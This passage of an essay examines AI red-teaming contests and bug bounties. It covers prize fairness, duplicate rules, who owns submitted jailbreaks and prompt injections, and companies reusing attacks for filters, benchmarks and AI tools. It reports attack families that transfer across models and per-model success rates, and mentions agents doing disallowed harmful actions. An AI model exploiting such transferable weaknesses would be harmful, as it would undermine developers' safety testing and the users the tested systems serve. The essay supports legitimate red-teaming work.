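Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that had nearly the same wording and worked in at least three scenarios. They found five such families. Each of the four broadest came from a single person. The largest had 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The fifth family, which covered three scenarios, came from nine people.

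A fair price for the largest family of attacks is hard to determine. At the average rate, its inventor would have earned about $292 for 63 successes. That is generous if the attacks are one idea with a few words changed, but very little if the idea reveals a weakness common to nine models. Knowing about such a weakness is worth far more to the models' developers than 63 unrelated tricks that each work once.

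Paying by quantity encourages people to repeat whatever works, so a bigger collection of attacks may just be the same attack many times over. Sponsors may not want the repeats. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack.

A flat rate also underpays attacks on the best-defended models. In the 2026 paper, attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. At the same price per success, the average attempt on Gemini would earn 17 times as much as the average attempt on Opus. Yet the 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus were especially informative, because they worked between 44% and 81% of the time when the researchers tried them on the other models.

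Hiding the models' names, as Gray Swan did, makes it harder to target the weak ones, but participants soon notice which models are easiest to break. The 2025 rule that a person could score only once for each behaviour on each model was a better remedy, because participants who had finished with the weak models had to move on to the strong ones to keep rising in the ranking. Sponsors could also pay a bonus for attacks that work widely, but they can measure this only after the event, so they would have to pay some participants weeks later.

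### The small print

Much of what a participant earns depends on seemingly administrative rules, such as how duplicates are handled. When two people independently find the same flaw in ordinary software, the company usually pays whoever reported it first. The other person has to trust the company that an earlier report exists. In the 2025 challenge, by contrast, two people who used the same trick on the same model both scored. For the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues removed entries from the data as duplicates only when the text, target model and scenario were all identical. That is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but if payment followed the same rule, someone could change one word and get paid again.

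Judges make mistakes, and automated judges can make many of them quickly. When a participant in the 2025 challenge appealed successfully, Gray Swan used the original submission time, so the mistake did not deprive them of a first-finder prize. The timing mattered because a difference of minutes could decide who won a $300 prize.

Some errors favour participants. The researchers later used a stricter automated judge to select attacks for their benchmark, so some attacks probably earned money without meeting the higher standard. Luck also affects who succeeds, because models don't always respond in the same way and the same text can succeed for one person and fail for another.

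Organisers sometimes change the terms after people have started. The early announcement of the 2025 challenge mentioned "$130K+" in prizes, and the fund grew to about $170,000 when two more sponsors joined, according to Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*. But a late change to the judging criteria, which GSMA's rules allow at any time, could make weeks of work worthless.

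Bans on automated tools protect people who work by hand, because a script that sends thousands of messages an hour could otherwise take most of a shared prize pool. The 2025 rules required participants to write every attack themselves. By the time of its weekly Proving Ground series, Gray Swan let participants use AI tools to help write attacks, as long as they sent each message by hand. This favours people who can afford the best AI tools. However, a complete ban would be almost impossible to enforce, because an organiser can count messages but can't easily tell who or what wrote them.

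Many countries tax prize money as income. Someone taxed at 30% keeps $700 of a $1,000 prize, and usually can't deduct the value of the unpaid hours spent winning it.

### Prices at the end of 2026

The largest prize fund on the Arena so far is the $300,000 for IPI Black, an indirect prompt injection contest that Gray Swan launched in October 2026, with new scenarios each week through 2 November. The fund is seven and a half times that of the previous contest on the same kind of attack, probably in part because suitable attackers have become scarcer now that the targets are agents. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that in 2024 skilled participants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Other companies are offering similar sums. The security firm CrowdStrike ran a $100,000 game about attacks on agents from 31 August to 29 September 2026, which it announced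 in *Agents of Chaos*.

Bounties have risen too. OpenAI's *Bug Bounty Program* offered $200 to $20,000 when it launched in April 2023. In March 2025 the company raised the maximum to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings (*Security on the path to AGI*). By then it had rewarded 209 submissions (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*), or about nine a month.

The November 2026 increase left that basic maximum unchanged but added bonuses that bring the highest possible payment to $172,000. The increases below the maximum will affect more people. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, and an ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and promised to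 make up the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. This is a fair way to handle a late change, although people paid shortly before that period might disagree.

These prices are for security flaws. OpenAI set up a separate programme for safety flaws, such as an agent performing a harmful action that its developer has disallowed, and it pays at most $7,500, Quinn reports for the technology site Digit. The maximum reward is therefore much lower for getting models to misbehave than for finding flaws in the software around them, except for people admitted to special programmes such as OpenAI's bio bounty.

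The maximum reward is also a poor guide to what people earn. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, gives unusually complete figures for the company's own programme, which covers ordinary software. In 2025, Sophos offered up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows security product. It paid a total of $9,600 for the seven valid reports it received on that product, with no reward above $2,000. About 420 researchers took part in the whole programme that year and shared $59,400, an average of roughly $141 each. Since the programme opened in 2017, Sophos has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions, fewer than one in five.

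### When AI writes the reports

AI has made it very easy to write a bug report that looks convincing. Sophos describes receiving a large number of weak reports, including one about a vividly described flaw that its engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce before finding it was invented. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used open-source tool cURL, ended its cash rewards in January 2026 out of frustration with such reports, so honest hunters lost the rewards too.

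Good reports are also becoming easier to produce. Sophos quotes Michael Skelton of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, who has seen skilled hunters find one way around a company's access controls and then use AI to look for the same weakness across all its systems. If each flaw earns a separate bounty, such a hunter could collect dozens of bounties for one insight, much as the inventor of a broad family of attacks can collect dozens of successes.

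Sponsors are responding by paying more for proof and depth. OpenAI now multiplies the basic bounty for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration isolates the flaw and helps its engineers fix it. It also pays larger bonuses to researchers who reach the higher tiers of a new loyalty scheme. Sophos recommends that programmes reward realistic, complicated attacks and new kinds of flaw rather than "bug counts", and test submitted demonstrations automatically before a person reads them. Bugcrowd has limited how fast people can submit reports and permanently bans those who mass-produce them.

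These changes make sense, but they move more unpaid work to the hunter. A hunter who could once report suspicious behaviour after an hour may now need a day to prove that it is dangerous, and the company may still reject the report or call it a duplicate. This is hardest on newcomers, who have no reputation and get the smallest loyalty bonuses. Sophos adds that programmes have traditionally told hunters to stop at the first rough sign of a flaw, so that they don't touch customers' data. If sponsors want stronger proof, they will have to give hunters a safe way to obtain it.

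Hunters also increasingly compete with the sponsor. OpenAI's engineers use the company's own models to find and reproduce flaws, and on 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced another internal security sprint with an outside firm. Companies can also see their own source code, which is usually hidden from outsiders. The flaws left for outsiders will probably be harder to find, which is another reason for the higher prices.

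### Training, reputation and jobs

Organisers also offer rewards other than money. Proving Ground awards points and skill labels, and the new Arena adds exercises for beginners and training certificates. Fredrikson told Kahn that undergraduates, even in non-technical subjects, could become fairly competent without years of experience. For someone like Marta, the translator, free practice with instant feedback may be worth more than an $86 share of a prize fund.

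The 2025 challenge also offered fast-tracked job interviews to about one participant in 200, while about one in 12 won cash. The interviews went to the ten people who had already won almost a third of the money, so they did not benefit the participants who had worked for free. Gray Swan did not report how many of the ten took up the offer or got a job.

At least one participant went on to work for Gray Swan. This person, one of the five who had tied at 924, became a red-team engineer there while keeping a main job in application security, according to the company's later interview with them. They already worked in the field, so their hiring is weak evidence of a beginner's prospects.

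Challenges seem to be a sideline even for committed participants. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5* describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old salaried security engineer at a games company who started breaking models for fun. In almost a year, Bettridge entered more than 1,000 Arena challenges and earned $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge.

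## Who owns a submitted attack

Most people who enter a challenge win nothing, but they still have their attacks, which they may want to publish, sell or enter in another contest. Whether they can depends mostly on the contract they accepted at sign-up, and a little on copyright and trade secret law. US law governs most of these contracts. Pennsylvania law applies to Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), Delaware law to HackerOne's general terms (2024), and California law to *AI Unlocked*, the rules of CrowdStrike's $100,000 game.

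### What the law protects

Copyright covers original writing as soon as the author writes it down. A long jailbreak with an invented scene, characters and dialogue can qualify, as a short story can. If it does, other people generally need the author's permission to copy it.

Copyright doesn't cover the method behind the text. The US Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" or discovery, however original. In *Baker v. Selden*, a nineteenth-century case, the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book on bookkeeping did not stop anyone from using the method it described. Likewise, someone who reads Marta's attack and understands why it works may write their own version.

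Very short texts usually have no copyright either. The US Copyright Office refuses to register words and short phrases such as names, titles and slogans, so anyone may be free to copy a six-word command that breaks a model, even if it is valuable. The threshold can be lower in Europe. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words could qualify if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. A command that someone chose only because it works would probably still not qualify.

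Copyright in a prompt is a separate question from copyright in the output it produces. The Copyright Office's January 2025 report on copyrightability concluded that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone the author of the output, because prompts give the user too little control over it. The report described prompts as essentially instructions that convey ideas, which copyright does not cover. In guidance from March 2023, the Office accepted that some prompts may themselves be creative enough for copyright.

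The Office also requires a human author. If a participant has a model write an attack and submits it unchanged, probably nobody owns a copyright in the text. This will come up more often now that Gray Swan lets participants in Proving Ground write attacks with AI tools.

Trade secret law can protect a method. US federal law covers information that is valuable because other people don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A jailbreak that only Daniel, the freelance tester, knows might qualify. But the protection ends once the method becomes public, and it doesn't stop others from finding the same method independently, which is quite likely when hundreds of people attack the same models.

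Submitting an attack can end its secrecy. CrowdStrike treats everything players submit as non-confidential and may publish it. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a submission is normally the confidential information of the company whose product the hacker tested.

Protection therefore depends mostly on contracts, which can restrict the use of a method or a six-word command even when copyright covers neither. But contracts bind only the people who accept them. If Daniel publishes his attack and a stranger copies the idea, neither Daniel nor Gray Swan has a contract with the stranger.

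### Keeping ownership or giving it away

Most organisers leave ownership with the author and take a licence. HackerOne (2026), for example, claims no ownership of anything its hackers submit.

Bugcrowd instead requires hackers to transfer ownership of all their "Testing Results", meaning information about vulnerabilities they discover on the systems under test. Where the law doesn't allow such a transfer, Bugcrowd gets a permanent exclusive licence, which would normally prevent even the author from using the material. Hackers also waive their moral rights, such as the right to credit for their work, although some countries, including France, don't let authors give these up. US law requires a signed document to transfer copyright, but in 2013 a federal appeals court held that clicking to accept a website's terms can count as a signature.

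Under Bugcrowd's standard terms, the assignment covers everything the hacker finds, whether or not it earns a reward. Only the first person to report an unknown flaw is promised a reward, and only if the report leads to a change in code or configuration. Wordfence, a security company for WordPress websites, has a fairer rule in its own bounty. It gets an exclusive licence only "Upon Reward Payment", so a hacker who earns nothing has not granted it.

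OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd, and as of 2024 its security brief adopted Bugcrowd's standard terms but gave OpenAI's own policy priority where they conflicted. The policy did not mention ownership, so Bugcrowd's assignment presumably applied. The safety bounty that OpenAI launched in March 2026 is also on Bugcrowd, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Few jailbreaks will come under these terms, because OpenAI (2026) excludes them from the safety bounty and instead runs occasional private campaigns for some kinds. But a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time can qualify.

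GSMA's published agreement for its 2025 challenge has no ownership clause. It covers only the process, the ranking and the requirements for entries. Players may have agreed to more on the day, since the schedule set aside ten minutes for explaining the rules and signing terms and conditions. If they did not, they kept their copyright, and a court would probably infer a narrow permission to judge the entries. The event took place in Barcelona, and Spanish copyright law fills such gaps in the author's favour. When a written grant does not specify its duration, territory or permitted uses, the law limits it to five years, the country where it was made, and the uses its purpose requires.

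### How far the licences reach

Before it relaunched the Arena in October 2026, Gray Swan took an "irrevocable, worldwide license to use and share the submission for any purpose", for itself and "its partners". Entrants could not withdraw this permission, and they could not tell who else it covered because the page containing the clause did not define "partners". The clause did not make the licence exclusive, so entrants could presumably give other people the same permission. Anyone who has joined since the relaunch would need to check the version they accepted.

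HackerOne takes two licences, one for itself and one for the customer whose product the hacker tests. Both last forever, and each holder can pass its licence on to others. The customer may use a submission only in connection with HackerOne's services, while HackerOne may use it for its own "business purposes", including developing products. HackerOne's licence also covers anything else a hacker makes available through the platform, which may include abandoned drafts.

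Both of Anthropic's bounties run on HackerOne, but Anthropic adds different terms to each. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, lets Anthropic use, share and publish the data indefinitely for safety research, model development and related purposes. This covers all data that participants submit to Anthropic's products in connection with the programme, so it seems to include failed attempts. In its security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, Anthropic takes full rights to use a report, but only "to address any vulnerabilities". It may share details with third parties when a fix requires it.

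CrowdStrike's rules contradict themselves on how long its licence lasts. Players give the company and its affiliates a "perpetual" licence to use, adapt and publish their entries, but two sentences later the rules limit the same licence to two years. Courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, so the two-year limit more likely applies. Players also waive any claim over similar products that CrowdStrike develops, so a player will find it very hard to object if the company later sells a defence that resembles their idea, even after the licence expires.

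In the US, authors can end most copyright licences after 35 years, whatever the contract says, so even an irrevocable licence may not last forever. Someone who entered an attack in 2026 could use this right in 2061, though by then the attack will probably be only of historical interest.

Organisers can also change their terms. Gray Swan and HackerOne both treat continued use of their services as acceptance of new terms, though HackerOne's hackers can object in writing. Anthropic's security bounty protects hackers better, because each report stays under the policy in force when the hacker submitted it.

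### Feedback

Under Gray Swan's general terms, users keep ownership of their inputs, although Gray Swan may use them to improve its services unless the two agree otherwise. But Gray Swan takes ownership of any ideas, know-how or techniques in "Feedback", which includes suggestions, comments and questions, and owes the user neither payment nor credit for them.

An attack and a suggestion can be hard to tell apart. Suppose Marta submits an attack with a note explaining why it works and how Gray Swan could block it. The attack is probably an input, since Gray Swan would hardly need the Arena licence if it already owned every entry. Her note looks like feedback, even though it may contain the more valuable idea. The general terms mainly address business customers, so it's unclear how far they apply to Arena players.

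HackerOne avoids most of this problem by taking a licence to feedback instead of owning it. The licence is just as permanent and also allows any use, but Marta could still offer the same suggestion to someone else.

### What the author must promise

Gray Swan's Arena terms required entrants to warrant, or promise, that they owned any copyright in the entry, that it infringed nobody's rights, that they knew of no conflicting contract, that they were not revealing anyone's secrets without permission, and that they had the legal power to submit it.

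Someone who writes an attack from scratch can usually promise all this, but many jailbreakers borrow from each other. If Marta copies two paragraphs from a post on a public Discord server, her first two promises may be false. People with jobs in security may not own even the attacks they write themselves, because in the US the employer normally owns what employees write as part of their work. Bugcrowd has hackers confirm that they have their employer's consent. CrowdStrike makes players register with a business email address and disqualifies entries that violate their employer's policies.

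HackerOne's version is harsher because it has hackers promise that no use of their data by HackerOne or the customer will infringe anyone's rights or break the law. Hackers can't know this, since they don't control how those companies use the data.

CrowdStrike's rules also require players to indemnify the company, which means covering its losses, including lawyers' fees, from claims connected with their participation or the use of an entry. The rules set no limit on this amount. HackerOne limits its own liability to a hacker to $1,000, and Gray Swan's Arena terms excluded all liability to entrants. CrowdStrike's game has only three prizes, and the many players who win nothing shouldn't have to accept an unlimited risk, even if a company is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist over a copied paragraph.

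Organisers don't always require entrants to guarantee that they own their entries. Under its terms for a hackathon, OpenAI accepted entries "as is", with no guarantee of ownership or that they didn't infringe anyone's rights. OpenAI could change the entries only for formatting.

| Terms | Owner | What the organiser may do | Author's freedom to reuse the attack | Author's promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
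| Gray Swan Arena, before October 2026 | Author | Use and share it for any purpose, as may its partners | Free after the challenge's prizes go out | Owns any copyright, infringes no rights, knows of no conflicting contract, reveals no secrets, has power to submit |
| HackerOne, May 2026 | Author | HackerOne: its business purposes. Customer: use connected with the service | Depends on the customer's policy | No use of the data will infringe rights or break the law |
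| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty | Author | Use, share and publish it for safety research, model development and related purposes | Needs Anthropic's consent | HackerOne's promises and an NDA |
| Anthropic, security bounty | Author | Use and share it to fix vulnerabilities | Can publish after Anthropic's confirmation | HackerOne's promises and authorship |
| Bugcrowd, including OpenAI's bounty | Bugcrowd | Anything | Needs consent | Has the consent of employer and others, will disclose all findings |
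| GSMA, published agreement of 2025 | No clause | No clause | No clause | No promise about ownership |
| CrowdStrike, 2026 | Author | Use, adapt and publish it, probably for two years | Free | Original work, authority to submit, no infringement, indemnity |

### Daniel's losing entry

Suppose Daniel spends sixty hours on an event and wins no prize, but he has one good attack, a 200-word text he wrote himself. He would like to publish it on his blog, sell it to an AI security company and enter it in a second contest.

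CrowdStrike's rules let participants publish their attacks immediately. Gray Swan's Arena terms made them wait until the organiser had awarded all the prizes, unless a challenge had its own rule. GSMA's published agreement contains no restriction on publication. On HackerOne, participants must follow the customer's policy, because HackerOne treats the content of submissions as confidential. Under Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, they need Anthropic's consent to publish, even after it has fixed the weakness. Bugcrowd's terms also require the customer's consent, including for duplicates and reports that the customer rejected. In its 2024 brief, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report.

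Selling the attack is harder. After a Gray Swan or CrowdStrike event, Daniel still owns the text and can sell it, but he can't offer the buyer exclusive use. After CrowdStrike's game he can't promise secrecy either, so a sensible buyer won't pay much. On HackerOne he owns the text but can't show it to a buyer until the customer agrees, and the same is true under Anthropic's NDA. On Bugcrowd he can't sell the text because he no longer owns it.

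A researcher who finds an ordinary security flaw through Anthropic's security bounty can report similar flaws to other affected companies and perhaps collect their bounties too. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) encourages researchers to send each affected company a separate report. But the researcher can't sell the details to an uninvolved security firm before Anthropic gives written confirmation.

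Whether Daniel can enter the same attack in a second contest depends on both contests' terms. If the second contest used Gray Swan's Arena terms, he would have to promise that he owned any copyright in the attack and knew of no conflicting contract. He could promise this after CrowdStrike's game, and after GSMA's challenge if the terms he signed on the day allowed it. After a HackerOne bounty, he would first need to clear the reuse with the customer under the confidentiality rules. After a Bugcrowd bounty, he would no longer own the attack, so the promise would be false. Entering Gray Swan's contest first wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because he couldn't then transfer all rights to Bugcrowd, as it expects.

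Bugcrowd's definition of Testing Results also fits ordinary bugs better than attacks on models. An ordinary bug usually affects one company's product, while Daniel's text may work on models from six companies. If he tries it on a second company's model, with permission, he has arguably discovered a new vulnerability there, but he did so with a text that Bugcrowd already owns. Bugcrowd's standard terms don't settle this case, so he should ask before he submits the text again.

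### How broad a licence should be

Organisers have good reasons to want permanent rights. To fix a weakness, engineers have to copy the attack, write variants of it, share it with contractors and try it on each new model. If participants could withdraw their attacks from a benchmark such as the one from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, researchers would no longer be comparing new models with old ones on the same test. Asking hundreds of participants for permission again would also be impractical, because some have probably stopped checking the email address they signed up with.

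This justifies an irrevocable licence to test and fix systems, but not one "for any purpose". Anthropic's security bounty shows that a company can tie its own rights to fixing vulnerabilities and still share details with outsiders. An organiser that wants to do more can ask everyone at the start. *Crowdsourcing AI and Machine Learning solutions for SDGs* (2024), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes AI challenges in which each submitter decides the intellectual property terms and ITU publishes their declarations. Those contests are for building AI systems, and a separate licence for each of several thousand attacks would be a nuisance, but a single tick box for commercial reuse would be easy to manage.

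A time limit on the licence makes more sense for publicity than for testing. A company rarely needs a player's entry for publicity for long. But developers can use old attacks to check that a weakness hasn't returned, so a licence that ends after two years could force them to throw away a useful test.

Terms that limit the purposes a submission can be used for have problems too. A company that blocks an attack in its own product is clearly fixing a vulnerability, but it is less clear whether building a filter that it also sells to others counts as a fix. Authors can seldom see what happens to their texts, so they may never find out about a breach of the terms. Since copyright doesn't cover methods, a copyright licence that allows only testing would not stop a company from learning how an attack works and selling a defence against it. To prevent that, the organiser would have to promise not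 to use the information in the submission for other purposes.

Taking ownership from unpaid hackers is the hardest to justify. An assignment gives customers some assurance that a hacker won't sell an unfixed flaw to someone else, but a confidentiality rule can do that without transferring ownership. HackerOne, which runs the same kind of business as Bugcrowd, leaves ownership with its hackers.

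## Commercial reuse of submissions in products and AI training

A company that wants to sell a prompt injection filter needs thousands of attacks and thousands of harmless messages to train a classifier to tell them apart. Harmless messages are easy to find, but varied attacks from inventive people are scarcer. Contests supply such attacks, and their judging has already established which ones worked.

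A company can also make money from submitted attacks without using them to train a model. If the attacks are unpublished, it can charge developers to test new models against them. It can also feed them to an automated tool that writes variants and tries them on a customer's system, and it can cite the number of attacks it has collected in its advertising.

### From Gandalf to Check Point

Lakera, a Zurich start-up, released its free online game Gandalf in May 2023. Players try to get a password out of a chatbot, and each level adds a stronger defence. When a player enters the right password, Lakera learns that the attack worked, so players label the attack data as they play.

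In October 2023 Lakera launched Lakera Guard, a paid service that checks the messages going into and out of a customer's AI application. The company said then that its database of attacks drew on public datasets, its own research and Gandalf. *Gandalf the Red*, a paper about the game that Lakera's researchers published in January 2025, found that some defences make an application less useful to ordinary people even when they block nobody. The researchers also released 279,000 of the players' attacks.

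Check Point, a large Israeli security company, announced in September 2025 that it was buying Lakera, for about $300 million according to press reports. It promoted the purchase partly by citing the more than 80 million attack patterns collected through Gandalf.

In a short notice on the game's page, Lakera told players that it might use their anonymised input to improve Gandalf and the company's products, and linked to its privacy policy. Players who read the notice had fair warning of commercial reuse, but "improve our products" is a vague way to say that their messages will help build a filter for sale. Removing names protects players' privacy but doesn't affect whether they deserve a share of the proceeds.

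### From the Arena to the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan presents the Arena to participants as a series of contests and to AI developers as a testing service. On a sales page titled *Test Safety at Scale*, it offers to have developers' models attacked before release. It advertises more than 23,000 participants and attacks "that haven't been published yet", and says developers can cite the findings in safety reports and regulatory submissions.

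Attacks remain useful after a contest ends, as with the benchmark from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and Gray Swan now tests models on a much larger scale. In early December 2026, its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* website had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan says the attacks it tests with come from the Arena's contests. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has held 19 challenges, with 8.5 million conversations and over $1 million in prizes, or roughly 12 cents per conversation.

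In the newest challenge, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke a model. Gray Swan also needs the other participants' failed attempts, because it ranks the models by breaks per attempt. The rates ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest.

Anyone may reuse the tracker's charts and their data, but Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. This reason is sound, because a developer that trained on the items could score well without making its model safer. The secrecy also helps Gray Swan's business, since developers would be unlikely to pay for a test they could download.

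The tracker also includes results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL under Gray Swan's own Cygnet brand. Gray Swan has an independence policy for the tracker, but contestants who thought they were helping to compare other companies' models may be surprised that their attacks also help Gray Swan promote its own.

### The HackerOne dispute

On 26 January 2026, HackerOne launched Agentic PTaaS, a service in which AI agents and human experts attack a customer's systems to find flaws. HackerOne promised that the service would finish in hours some work that would take people days. It described the agents as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence informed by years of testing" real companies' systems (HackerOne, 2026).

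Hackers had been sending HackerOne detailed reports for more than a decade, and some asked whether those reports had been used to train the agents. A good report explains where a flaw is, how to exploit it and why it matters, which is what an automated attacker would need to learn.

According to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, which summarises reporting by The Register, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, denied that the company trains generative AI on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through third parties. Sprague added that HackerOne's AI system, Hai, was meant to speed up validation and rewards, not to replace researchers. Two competing platforms, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, also said that their policies rule out training AI models on researchers' data. Both hold researchers responsible for what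 they submit using AI tools.

The denial did not explain what the "exploit intelligence" was. HackerOne's *H1 Continuous Testing & Agentic Pentest*, a technical guide, describes it as methods that experts developed through research and real-world experience, including the expertise of the hacker community, without reusing confidential reports. If so, hackers' knowledge may still reach the product through HackerOne's staff. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* points out that HackerOne advertises another product, H1 Validation, with "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data", which a hacker could easily take to mean old reports.

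In spring 2026, two HackerOne managers promised in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* that neither the company nor its AI suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, would train AI on confidential customer or researcher data (Singh and Prins, 2026).

New terms followed on 11 May. The previous version (HackerOne, 2025) allowed the company to use submissions to provide its services, and to improve them consistent with its confidentiality rules. The new licence covers the company's business purposes in general, including product development. It no longer mentions confidentiality, but the general terms that contain those rules still apply. The new terms also restrict the customers' licence, which previously had no stated purpose.

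The community terms do not repeat the promise not to train AI. A new AI clause instead refers hackers to HackerOne's online documentation, which the company can edit far more easily than a contract. Given its timing, the new licence looks like a response to the dispute, but HackerOne may simply have wanted it to cover its growing range of AI products.

### Four meanings of "training"

Suppose Daniel, the freelance tester, reports that customers of an online shop can claim the same refund twice. A company could use his report in four ways that people often call "training".

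Training in the strict sense changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model trained on Daniel's report and thousands of others might get better at finding refund flaws in other shops. His contribution would then be hard to remove, because it isn't stored in any one place.

With retrieval, software stores the report in a database and looks it up when it is relevant. This doesn't change the model, and deleting the report from the database ends the use. HackerOne's *We’re Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program* describes an agent that flags similar or duplicate reports across programmes.

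A company can also give a model the report as context for one task. An employee of the shop might ask the model to summarise the report or check whether the repair works. If the model's supplier keeps no data, the model retains nothing after the task.

Finally, a company can use outcomes to tune a workflow. If an agent wrongly rejects Daniel's report, a human reviewer may correct the decision and rewrite the agent's instructions so that it recognises such flaws in future. This improves the product for everyone without changing the model's weights. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu recommends teaching a model the product's known false positives and its rules on duplicates, and calls this "training" too. This broader use of the word helps explain why hackers and companies misunderstand each other.

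### What the promises exclude

HackerOne clearly rules out the first use for generative models, though its statements leave some minor gaps. Singh and Prins promise only not to train on "confidential" data, while the technical guide covers customer and researcher data in general. The difference matters mainly for already public reports, which other companies could train on anyway. HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust* explains that the company has also long used older kinds of machine learning for tasks such as classifying vulnerabilities. A promise about generative AI doesn't cover those. HackerOne's *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* define customer input to include material for fine-tuning an AI feature on a customer's behalf. That is hard to reconcile with a blanket ban, unless the company means that customers may ask for fine-tuning.

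HackerOne does not rule out retrieving researchers' submissions or using them as context for its AI. Singh and Prins list submissions among the data that the AI uses to carry out tasks. The agents that attack customers' systems are more restricted and can access an existing report only if a user supplies it, for instance to retest a fix.

It is harder to say whether the promise excludes tuning. The technical guide says that HackerOne doesn't use researcher data to "otherwise improve" its models or agents. But Lee (2026) writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that analysts give feedback "that we use to improve accuracy" to the agents that sort incoming reports, and that researchers' complaints about wrong decisions have been among the biggest drivers of improvement. These agents now process close to half of all reports. HackerOne could answer that feedback about a report is not the report itself,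 and that sorting reports is different from hunting for flaws. Both distinctions are reasonable, but a hacker who reads "otherwise improve" would probably not think of either.

A platform's promise also doesn't control what its customers do. Elastic, a software company that receives reports through HackerOne, built its own AI system to analyse and reproduce them. The system runs on Elastic Workflows, a product the company sells, and Elastic built it partly to test that product under real load and request new features. Hackers' reports therefore help improve a commercial product even if no model is trained on them.

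The statements by Bugcrowd and Intigriti, as SC Media reports them, cover model training but not the other three uses. A promise not to train wouldn't restrict Gray Swan's private benchmarks either, since testing a model doesn't change its weights.

### Does a broad licence amount to informed consent?

A person who accepts a licence "for any purpose" has given legal permission, but informed consent also requires them to know and understand the facts that would matter to their decision. These include how the company intends to use the submission, not just which uses the licence permits.

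A similar problem arose in medicine when John Moore's doctor used cells from Moore's removed spleen to develop a commercially valuable cell line without telling him. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California held that Moore couldn't claim ownership of the cells but could sue over the doctor's failure to disclose a financial interest. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor owes patients a special duty that a game company doesn't owe players, but the case shows that someone can be entitled to know about a commercial plan without owning what the plan is based on.

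US rules on research with human subjects now require researchers, where appropriate, to tell donors whether their biological samples may be used for profit and whether the donors will share in that profit. An organiser could state the same two facts in a sentence above the sign-up button: "We will use your attacks to build products that we sell, and you will not receive a share."

Organisers may not be able to predict every use of a submission, so broad permission seems acceptable for uses that nobody has thought of yet. But they have no good reason to be vague about a product that is already on sale. A seller doesn't usually have a right to know the buyer's plans, and someone who sells an old car can't complain if the new owner runs it as a taxi. However, the seller of a car knows roughly what it is worth and gets paid for it, while a player who types into a free game may not realise that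 the messages have any value.

Later changes to a platform's terms are a problem because people can't consent to terms that don't exist yet. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company that quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training may be acting unfairly or deceptively. A platform that wants wider rights over old submissions should therefore ask the submitters, and shouldn't treat their next login as consent.

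Some people are never given terms to accept, such as members of the jailbreaking Discord server that John V says security start-ups have scraped. He did not name the companies, and found the practice "hilarious" more than outrageous. The server's organisers told Latent Space that they require partners to make everything open source. Open-source enthusiasts may well accept public reuse of their work, but that is different from agreeing that companies may take it and keep their own results closed.

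### Paying people to build their competitor

Even with full disclosure, the work may make participants poorer in the long run. A tool could do this without replacing every hacker, just by finding the common flaws that many of them rely on for income.

Automated tools already compete with hackers. An AI system from XBOW topped HackerOne's US leaderboard after reporting 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Sprague told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that it will become harder to earn money from routine findings because companies have less reason to pay for what tools can find.

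Sprague expects people to keep an advantage where a flaw depends on how a business works, as Daniel's refund flaw does. In HackerOne's own survey, 68% of responding researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier.

Total payouts can rise without the typical hacker earning more. The CyberSec Guru cites HackerOne figures for March 2026, when submissions were 76% higher than a year before and the valid share had stayed at about a quarter. If that month was typical of the half-year, the average payout per valid report fell by about 28% (1.26 ÷ 1.76 ≈ 0.72). The estimate is rough because the surge began only in February and some valid reports earn nothing.

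A bounty pays for one flaw in one customer's system. If a platform turned the method behind Daniel's report into a check that it ran for a thousand customers, he would have been paid only for the first use. Paying people to help automate their own work is not wrong in principle, but programmers who do this for employers receive a salary for the automation itself. The CyberSec Guru makes a similar argument, but gives no evidence that HackerOne reuses confidential reports in this way.

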